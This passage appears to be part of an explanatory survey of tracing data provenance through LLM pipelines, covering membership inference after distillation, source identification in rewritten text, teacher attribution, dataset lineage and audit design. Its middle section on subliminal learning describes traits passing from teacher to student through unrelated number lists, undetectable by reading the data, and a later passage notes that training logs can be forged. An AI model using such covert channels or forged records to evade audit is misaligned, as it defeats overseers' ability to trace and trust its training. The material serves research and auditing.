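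Jagielski and colleagues tested students for examples that only the teacher had trained on. In one experiment, a teacher trained on 30,000 small photographs, and a student learned from its predictions on other photographs. They used a version of LiRA whose reference models went through both training and distillation. On average, the student revealed less than the teacher, but distillation gave many photographs almost no protection. For 5% of the photographs, it lowered the test's accuracy by less than 8 percentage points.

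In the most striking case, the test could tell with 73% accuracy whether a photograph of a red parrot had been in the teacher's data, based on predictions about ten other images. Only two of those images showed birds. The others were mostly reddish objects, which the teacher rated as slightly more bird-like because it had trained on the parrot. The students in this study learned from the teacher's full list of probabilities, which contains more information than a sampled text does.

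The usual tests are much weaker for a newer method called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answer and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which the teacher also sees a reference answer that the student never sees. Training doesn't directly make that reference answer more likely, so the student's loss on it is weak evidence of membership. On one mathematics model, a loss test had an AUC of 0.516, where 0.5 is chance.

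Their method, Leaky, scores what the student writes:

1. Give the student the question and the reference answer, and have it write eight new answers.
2. Compute the probability of each token in these answers given the question alone, under the student and under eight reference models that trained without the record.
3. Subtract the highest log-probability among the reference models from the student's. A positive gap means that the student was more confident than all of them.
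4. Average the gaps over all tokens, giving negative gaps only a small weight.

Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, Leaky had an average AUC of 0.875. The best older test for each student averaged 0.614, but this rose to 0.826 when the older tests scored the same newly written answers. Most of the improvement comes from testing the student's own writing, not from the new formula. The tester needs a lot of information, including the student's starting model, the teacher, the training settings and similar data for the reference models. If the developers in the recall example had trained the student this way, a negative result from a loss test on a question and its reference answer would be almost no evidence that they hadn't used it.

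### Rewritten text

In many pipelines, another model rewrites the synthetic text before training. Armstrong (2026), in *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing*, measured how this affects attempts to identify which model wrote a text. A classifier trained on word frequencies correctly identified which of seven models had written a financial-risk summary for 98.7% of the original texts. Accuracy fell only to 96.7% after the texts were translated into another language and back, but to 53.1% after another model paraphrased them and to 29.0% after a rewrite in the style of company filings. Guessing would be right about 14% of the time.

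However, most of the evidence remained in the rewritten text. A similar classifier, based on letter sequences, was more than 99% accurate when trained on examples of the same kinds of rewriting. When one kind was left out of training, accuracy on that kind averaged 95.7%, and was 83.4% for restyling. The first classifier failed because it relied on the wrong patterns. Failing to detect a source in rewritten text is therefore weak evidence that no trace of it remains.

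Armstrong also let a classifier decline to answer when it was uncertain. This worked for paraphrases, where the classifier almost never gave a single wrong name. After restyling, it confidently named the wrong model for 41% of the texts, and for 86% of the texts by the worst-affected model. It still distinguished generated text from human text almost perfectly in both cases, but the human texts were extracts from filings and the generated ones were summaries, so it may have recognised the type of document.

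Ordinary membership tests can also fail when the training text has been rewritten. In *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training*, Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on Wikipedia articles, and a loss-based test on those articles had an AUC of 1.00. When they trained the model instead on versions that GPT-4o had rewritten in a lyrical style, the AUC for the original articles was 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

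Their defence for rights holders, Synthesis Data Reversion (SDR), tries to rewrite the originals as the developer might have. In the first stage, a helper model rewrites opening sentences in 23 styles, such as lyrics or instructions, and SDR keeps the five styles that the suspected model continues most confidently. SDR then rewrites whole texts in these styles, both the owner's and comparable ones that the suspected model never saw, and chooses the style in which a membership test best separates the two groups. In the second stage, the suspected model continues some of the rewritten openings. The helper model looks for details such as vivid imagery in these continuations and adds them to its instructions. SDR keeps a change only if it improves the test.

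On a model with 6.9 billion parameters, this raised the average AUCs of five membership tests from 0.64–0.69 to 0.69–0.77. The gains were similar when the developer's style was not among the 23. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the tests found 19–30% of the rewritten texts, up from 9–15%. That may be enough to detect the use of a large collection, but not of a single article.

SDR searches for the instructions that make the owner's texts stand out, so it could pick up a chance difference. Li and colleagues checked for this with a model trained on neither the originals nor a rewritten version, and the AUC stayed near 0.5. An owner who wants a valid p-value should still choose the instructions using one half of the texts and run the test on the other half. In the recall example, the company could have a model turn its statement into question-and-answer pairs and test the student on those.

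### Traits carried by unrelated data

The methods so far assume that the synthetic data has something to do with what the student learned. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described a case in which it doesn't, called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment:

1. Instruct a teacher to love a certain animal, such as the wolf.
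2. Ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
4. Fine-tune a student on them, starting from the same model as the teacher but without the instruction.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

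The effect appears most reliably when teacher and student start from the same model. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, attribute this to accidental connections in the weights. The instruction to love an animal slightly changes which numbers the teacher picks, for reasons unrelated to what the numbers mean. A student with the same connections shifts towards preferring the animal when it learns to pick those numbers. Hadley and Gultepe tested this explanation by adding the same random noise to the weights of both models. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the numbers carried meaning. The explanation also fits earlier findings that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal.

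Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is an artefact of LoRA. The rank of LoRA's added matrices limits how complex a change they can make. The rate of wolf mentions was 1.0% at rank 2, peaked at rank 32 and fell back to 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. A student model trained with Qwen's standard prompt mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers without that prompt.

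In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) provide evidence against the LoRA explanation. When they trained only the student's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into lists of numbers, traits still passed from teacher to student, even in models that had shown no effect with the usual LoRA training. LoRA's settings clearly matter in the standard experiment, but the effect doesn't seem to require LoRA.

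They also show that the number lists contain enough information to identify the teacher's instruction. Under any system prompt, the original model's expected loss on the teacher's numbers is a constant plus a measure of how far its predictions are from the teacher's. This measure is zero only for the teacher's own prompt. Their method, SALVE, searches for the prompt with the lowest loss and has the model put it into words. It named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard search methods never did. SALVE also recovered the animal from datasets that had no visible effect on the student.

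There is some evidence of wider transfer. Draganov and colleagues (2026), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that traits can pass between different models if the teacher's answers cover a broad range of subjects. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) used only number lists to train models that handle both text and images. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's favourite thing. An image generator that used a student of a cat-loving teacher to read its prompts drew cats more often, by about 9 percentage points for one prompt. Students whose teacher hated cats still named cats as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. A tracer who finds a link to cats therefore can't tell whether the teacher was instructed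 to love or hate them.

Tracing by content fails with subliminal learning because no item in the data mentions the trait. A keyword search for "wolf" would find nothing, and neither would a person reading all 10,000 lists. Deleting the lists and retraining would show that they influenced the student, but not why, because the trait came from the teacher's system prompt, which isn't part of the dataset. A log of the teacher's full prompts would include it. Without that log, developers can try SALVE or look for the trait in the student. Amjith and colleagues could identify the trait from the weight changes in nearly every student.

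### Identifying the teacher

Sometimes the main question is which model wrote the training data. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web.

Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained small GPT-2 students, each on text from one of five teacher models, and tried to identify the teacher from the student's outputs. Measuring the similarity between student and teacher texts was almost useless (AUC about 0.52, where chance is 0.5), and so was checking which teacher assigned the student's text the highest probability. A classifier based on part-of-speech patterns, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun, worked better. It identified the correct teacher in 51% to 71% of cases, depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

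The teacher is much easier to identify when an earlier version of the student is available. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much better the student predicts each candidate teacher's text than the earlier version did. If the loss fell from 1.2 to 0.9 on one candidate's text and from 0.6 to 0.5 on another's, the method would choose the first because its loss fell more, even though the student still predicts the second's text better. With four candidates, this method identified the teacher almost perfectly for 19 students. Choosing the candidate with the lowest current loss was right for 29% of one teacher's students and for none of the other two teachers' students. Each student had a single teacher and no training after distillation.

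Released models have often been trained further after distillation. In *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore tested twelve public models that other groups had developed from two students of DeepSeek-R1. Their method, SCOUT, needs only text. It counts sequences of three to five word types in each candidate teacher's answers, ignores those that all candidates use about equally, and measures how close the student's answers are to each candidate's. It then compares this distance with the usual distance between that candidate and the others, so that it doesn't favor a candidate merely for having an average style.

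The table shows how many of the twelve models each method correctly traced to DeepSeek-R1, using two sets of mathematics questions and two of general conversation.

| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT (Jang and colleagues) | 12 and 12 | 12 and 12 |
| Comparison with the model from before distillation (Rawat and colleagues) | 12 and 12 | 0 and 4 |
| Comparison with the already distilled model (Rawat and colleagues) | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 |
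| Word-type classifier (Wadhwa and colleagues) | 9 and 9 | 1 and 1 |

The teacher's style evidently survived further fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But the twelve models descend from two closely related students of one teacher, and two of the twelve were later trained again on DeepSeek-R1's answers, so they are weaker evidence than twelve independent successes. If SCOUT names no teacher, that means only that the current text doesn't favour any candidate. SCOUT may also confuse successive versions of one model, or a teacher with another of its students. A radioactivity test can give stronger evidence if the teacher's owner watermarked its outputs.

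### Family trees of datasets

Developers often build a training dataset from older ones, some of which are already synthetic. In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed these links for data used after pretraining. They started with 83 popular datasets. For each one, AI agents read the documentation, papers and blog posts and listed the datasets used to build it, leaving out those mentioned only for comparison. The software removed impossible links, such as a source newer than the dataset supposedly built from it, and sent doubtful cases to human experts. It repeated the process for every source it found, until it had 430 datasets and 971 links. *OpenDataArena* (2025) describes the same approach.

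The tree revealed overlaps that a single dataset's documentation would not show. One collection, open-instruct-v1, included another dataset through more than one path, and 46% of its entries were redundant. Caco-1.3M, a mathematics dataset, contained 38% of the questions in the Omni-Math benchmark. Its makers had inherited these questions from older datasets and had not added the benchmark themselves. A model trained on Caco-1.3M could therefore score well on Omni-Math because it had seen the questions, and someone who checked only the dataset's direct sources would miss the reason.

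Each link in the tree represents a source mentioned in the documentation, so undocumented sources are missing. The links connect whole datasets rather than individual entries, so the researchers compared the texts themselves to measure the overlaps. In the recall example, the tree might lead from the student's 1,000 pairs to the collection of summaries, but a tracer would need the agent's log to get from there to the company's statement.

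## Choosing and combining methods to audit a whole pipeline

Tracing the student's answer back to a retrieved document takes more than one method, because the evidence changes form along the way. The table compares the main methods.

| | Database provenance | Prompt removal tests | Influence functions | Membership inference | Data watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answered | Which inputs produced this result, and how did they combine? | Does the output change without this passage? | Which training examples made this answer more likely? | Was this text in the training data? | Did the model train on the marked data? |
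| Access needed | The queries and their input data | The full prompt and the same model | Weights and training data | Usually token probabilities, plus comparable unused texts | The model's outputs or probabilities, plus the secret key or unused marks |
| When to set it up | Before the run, or later if the input data still exist | Afterwards, if someone saved the prompt | Afterwards, though some versions need checkpoints from training | Afterwards | Before the data are published |
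| Cost | Usually low | At least one model call per passage | Minutes for a small fine-tuning set, far too much for most pretraining corpora | One pass per text, or many extra trained models for the strongest tests | Low, apart from changing the data |
| Kind of guarantee | Exact, for steps with fixed rules | A measured effect, for one prompt and one model | An estimate with no general limit on its error | Statistical, and only as good as the comparison texts | A valid p-value, if the owner drew the mark at random |
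| Typical failure | Stops at a model call | Misses passages that can replace each other | Ranks the wrong examples first | Mistakes a difference in date or style for membership | Filtering or rewriting removes the mark |

Pang and colleagues divide tracing methods into those that place a marker beforehand and those that infer a source afterwards. They call the first group deterministic, which is too strong for watermarks because even a good test can produce false positives. But the division is useful for planning, because by the time someone asks for an audit, it is too late to mark the data.

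### The order of an audit

Suppose the recall agent has the stricter instruction to give a figure only if a press item reports it and an official notice confirms it. An audit of the whole pipeline could then take five steps. The results in this example are invented.

1. State the question and the unit. "Where did 12,000 come from?" is too vague to test. "Would the student have been less likely to answer 12,000 if the agent had not read the regulator's notice, C?" is testable, and its unit is a document. The unit could also be a sentence or a dataset. The auditor should also decide in advance which answers count as the same claim, such as "about 12,000".
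2. Recover the records. The log shows that all four documents were in the agent's prompt and that its summary gives the figure. A text search finds the figure in 40 of the 1,000 pairs.
3. Test each link. The auditor deletes C from the agent's prompt and checks the new summary, deletes the figure from the summary and checks the teacher's new pairs, and fine-tunes a student without the 40 pairs. The last test needs several runs and a control, because retraining alone changes some answers.
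4. Rerun the whole pipeline with and without C, if the components are still available.
5. Report what the tests established and what they left open.

The choice of unit affects what a result means. For example, a dataset can influence an answer even if no single document in it does. According to *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (2025), a study of attribution to training stages such as pretraining and fine-tuning, the same calculation works for a single training step or an entire stage, but the scores have different interpretations.

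Sometimes the second step is enough. In a project described in *Beyond Memory* (2026), a test showed that an agent was filling in answers from its training data when it couldn't read a web page. The team had kept detailed records of every question, so a researcher could check the earlier experiments without rerunning them.

For the third step, *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) recommends keeping everything before a decision fixed, changing only what the model sees at that point, and comparing several samples of its next action. It objects to full reruns because they are expensive and can diverge for unrelated reasons. That is a good reason to start with single links, but testing one action can't show whether the change reaches the final answer.

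### What to save beforehand

An auditor can rerun a pipeline only if its operator saved the parts. The most important are:

- the text of every source as the agent retrieved it;
- the agent's full log, and the same record of prompts and settings for the teacher;
- the exact version of every model, with its weights where possible;
- the random seeds, and the current position of every random number generator;
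- a link from each synthetic example to the inputs the teacher had when it wrote it.

A hash of each source is useful too. RAND's *Data Provenance* lists hashing and digital signatures among the ways to check that a document is authentic and unaltered. But a lost page can't be recovered from its hash, so the operator needs to keep the text as well.

It is easy to overlook recording which source each synthetic example came from. Without that record, a later checker has to search for a passage that looks about right, and may find the wrong one. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, therefore keeps a record for each example, and software can add entries to it but can't change existing ones. It also keeps rejected examples and the reasons for rejecting them.

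Random seeds alone may not be enough to reproduce a run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved the state of a simulated environment at 24 points and reran it from each one, using a fixed program in place of a language model. Reruns from the same saved state always behaved identically. But they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state did not include how far the program had got in its sequence of random numbers. Once this was included, the reruns matched the original at all 24 points. Comparing the reruns only with each other would not have revealed the problem, so an auditor should check a rerun against the original.

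The auditor also has to decide how closely a replay must match the original run. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for testing agents. With the original settings, 42 runs reproduced exactly. When the researchers reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Most of the difference came from the text of login-token expiry times. When they compared only the final databases and test results, 66 runs matched with the original settings and 70 with the resets. Small differences in text may not matter when software repeats fixed code, but a live agent reads the text and could react to it.

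### Running everything with and without C

In the fourth step, the auditor runs the whole pipeline ten times, five with C and five without it. Each time, the agent writes a new summary, the teacher writes 1,000 new pairs, and the developers train a new student from the same starting model. The student answers "12,000" in all five runs with C and in one of the five runs without it.

If C made no difference, the six runs with this answer would be equally likely to be any six of the ten. There are 252 ways to choose which five runs include C, and in 6 of them all five chosen runs give the answer, so the one-sided exact p-value is 6/252, or about 0.024. This is fairly good evidence that C influenced the student's answer, but ten runs are too few to estimate precisely how much. The 95% confidence intervals for the share of runs with the answer are 48% to 100% with C and 1% to 72% without it.

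The auditor must also have chosen C in advance. An auditor who tests all four documents and reports the best result should multiply the p-value by four, which gives about 0.095. With six runs in each group and again only one positive result without C, the corrected p-value would be 0.03.

The rerun tests the whole pipeline, including how it adapts when C is removed, which tests of single links miss. Without C, the agent might search again and find another notice, or the teacher might supply the figure from its own training. The figure would then still appear even if every recorded link from C to the student were strong. Small effects at several links could also combine into a large one.

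In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) tested how well a document's usefulness on its own predicts its effect on a search agent's whole run. They had an agent with 7 billion parameters answer 1,000 questions, then deleted each document it had read, one at a time, and reran the search from that point. They scored each deletion's effect on the final answer, the next search and the number of turns, and compared this score with how much the document alone helped a model answer the question. Across 23,322 cases, the rank correlation was −0.026, which is practically zero. For example, one question was which party a governor of Hawaii belonged to. A passage that named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party was useless on its own, yet the agent needed her name for its next search.

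The correlation may exaggerate the difference between the two measures, because only 3.3% of the documents were any help on their own, which leaves little variation to correlate. However, the correlation was also near zero when the researchers used relevance scores from search software instead. They compared each deletion with a single original run, and on average the answers became slightly better after a deletion. Some of the apparent effects therefore probably come from the agent's sensitivity to any change in its prompt.

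The recall audit needs five new runs with C as well as the five without it, to separate such variation from the effect of C. Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay* that rerunning an agent from a given step also redraws every later random choice, so even an irrelevant change can appear to have an effect. If the pipeline gave 12,000 in only 60% of runs with C, the answer would be missing from 40% of runs without C even if C had no influence. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a control called a paired placebo, in which the run is restored and continued with the agent's original action in the same way as with the changed action.

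The result also depends on how the auditor removes C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the example of two assassins aiming at a dictator. One fires, and the other would have fired if she hadn't. Her shot caused the death, although the dictator would have died anyway. Similarly, if the auditor deletes C from the search index, the agent may find a copy of the notice on another site and write the same summary. This shows whether the figure would have appeared without C, but not whether the agent used C. To test whether the agent used C, the auditor should delete it from the search results and not allow a replacement.

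The auditor should also read the log of the one run that gave 12,000 without C. The agent may have ignored its instruction, or the student may have learned the figure elsewhere. The auditor can then report that all four documents reached the agent, that 40 pairs contain the figure, and that C made the answer more likely. The report should also say that it is still unknown which of the 40 pairs mattered and how large C's effect was. Wang and colleagues call a link a "candidate" when content may have passed from a source to a claim but nobody has established support. That label would suit the other documents here until someone tests them.

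### How errors build up

If no rerun is possible, the auditor has to rely on the chain of links. Suppose there are four links, and a method finds the right source for each one 90% of the time. If the errors are independent, the whole trace is right 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 66%. If they are not, the figure can be anywhere from 60%, when no two errors ever occur in the same trace, to 90%, when errors at all four links always occur together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, 2026), a doctoral thesis, proves a related limit. For a pipeline designed to be hard to trace, with $k$ stages and an error rate of $\varepsilon$ at each, the total error is at least $1-(1-\varepsilon)^k$, though an ordinary pipeline may be easier to trace.

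Keeping several possible sources at each link makes the trace less likely to miss the right one, but the number of paths grows quickly. With three parents per step, there are up to 81 paths after four steps. There are usually fewer distinct documents than paths, since many paths meet at the same document, and recursive tracing can merge those paths. Even so, a person checking 81 paths by hand may do each check badly.

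### Why the scores cannot be multiplied

Multiplying scores from different methods along a path does not produce a meaningful score for the source. Suppose a removal test gives C a score of 1.10, an influence function gives a pair a score of 0.02, and a membership test on that pair gives a p-value of 0.03. The product, 0.00066, combines a change in log-probability, a predicted change in loss, and a p-value, which is lower when the evidence is stronger.

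Using the same measure for every link doesn't solve the problem. Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2009), in *Why so? or Why no?*, define a source's responsibility as $1/(1+k)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that must change before the result depends on that source. If A, B and C are each enough for the summary to give the figure, A has a responsibility of 1/3 for it. Now suppose a second summary, based on one other document, also gives the figure, and either summary is enough for the final answer. The first summary has a responsibility of 1/2. Multiplying gives A a responsibility of 1/6, but the correct value is 1/4, because three documents have to go before the answer depends on A. The rule they prove is

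$$\rho = \frac{1}{1/\rho_1 + 1/\rho_2 - 1},$$

which gives 1/(3 + 2 − 1), or 1/4. It holds only if A has no way to affect the answer except through the first summary.

Even if a source influenced a summary and the summary influenced an answer, the source may not have influenced the answer. Suppose C's only effect on the summary is to add the word "provisional". The summary influenced the student's answer, but the student would have answered 12,000 without C. A similar problem arose with derivation in the PROV standard. According to Paul Groth (2013), in *Re: prov-o rec confusion*, the standard's working group could not agree whether something derived from a summary is also derived from the summary's sources, so the standard doesn't assume it.

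*Causes and Explanations* reports a suggestion by the philosopher Hall that may explain why it seems natural to think of causes as forming chains. Hall distinguishes causes that help produce an effect from causes that the effect merely depends on, and only the first kind form chains. Software copying a figure from file to file resembles production, but the influence that removal tests measure is dependence.

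### How many reruns an audit needs

Suppose the agent's run has five steps, with 20 passages in the prompt at each. Deleting each passage in turn and taking four samples each time requires 20 × 5 × 4 = 400 model calls, plus 20 calls with nothing deleted as a control. These calls test only how a deletion affects the next output. If the agent has to continue to the end after each deletion, a deletion at the first step needs five calls per sample, one at the second step needs four, and so on, for a total of 1,200. These figures don't include the teacher or the student.

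Four samples is also a small number. If a claim appears in all four samples with a passage and in none of the four without it, the one-sided exact p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. If it also appears in one of the four without the passage, the p-value rises to 0.07. An auditor who makes 100 such comparisons could expect about one p-value as low as 0.014 by chance, so these tests are suitable for choosing which passages to examine further, but not for drawing a final conclusion.

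Deleting passages in groups takes fewer calls than deleting them one at a time. Four groups of five passages at each step need 80 calls plus the control, and the auditor can then test single passages within the groups that affect the output. Computing Shapley values would take many more calls.

The end-to-end test of C needs only ten runs, but each run requires generating 1,000 new pairs and training a new student. If the teacher writes one pair per call, testing a single document takes 10,000 calls. It therefore makes sense to select one or two documents with the link tests, which take less compute, and do full reruns only for those.

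### With only the finished model

An outsider who can only question the student can't run any of these tests on the pipeline. They can read C and confirm that it supports the answer, but this doesn't show that the answer came from C, because A and B contain the same figure. A membership test on C would help little, because the student never trained on C itself.

Zhang and colleagues accept watermarks as one kind of evidence, but a watermark in the teacher's output would link the student to the teacher, not to C. The best evidence for C may be a distinctive detail. Suppose only C gave the figure as 12,037 (again an invented number) and the student repeatedly gave exactly that answer. The figure would then probably have come from C or a text based on it, though the outsider still couldn't tell by what route.

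The outsider could also ask the developer for records, but a log produced during a dispute may not settle it. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) shows that a model's owner can forge a training log in which the same model appears to have been trained without a particular example. A log is more convincing if an independent party held its hash before anyone complained.
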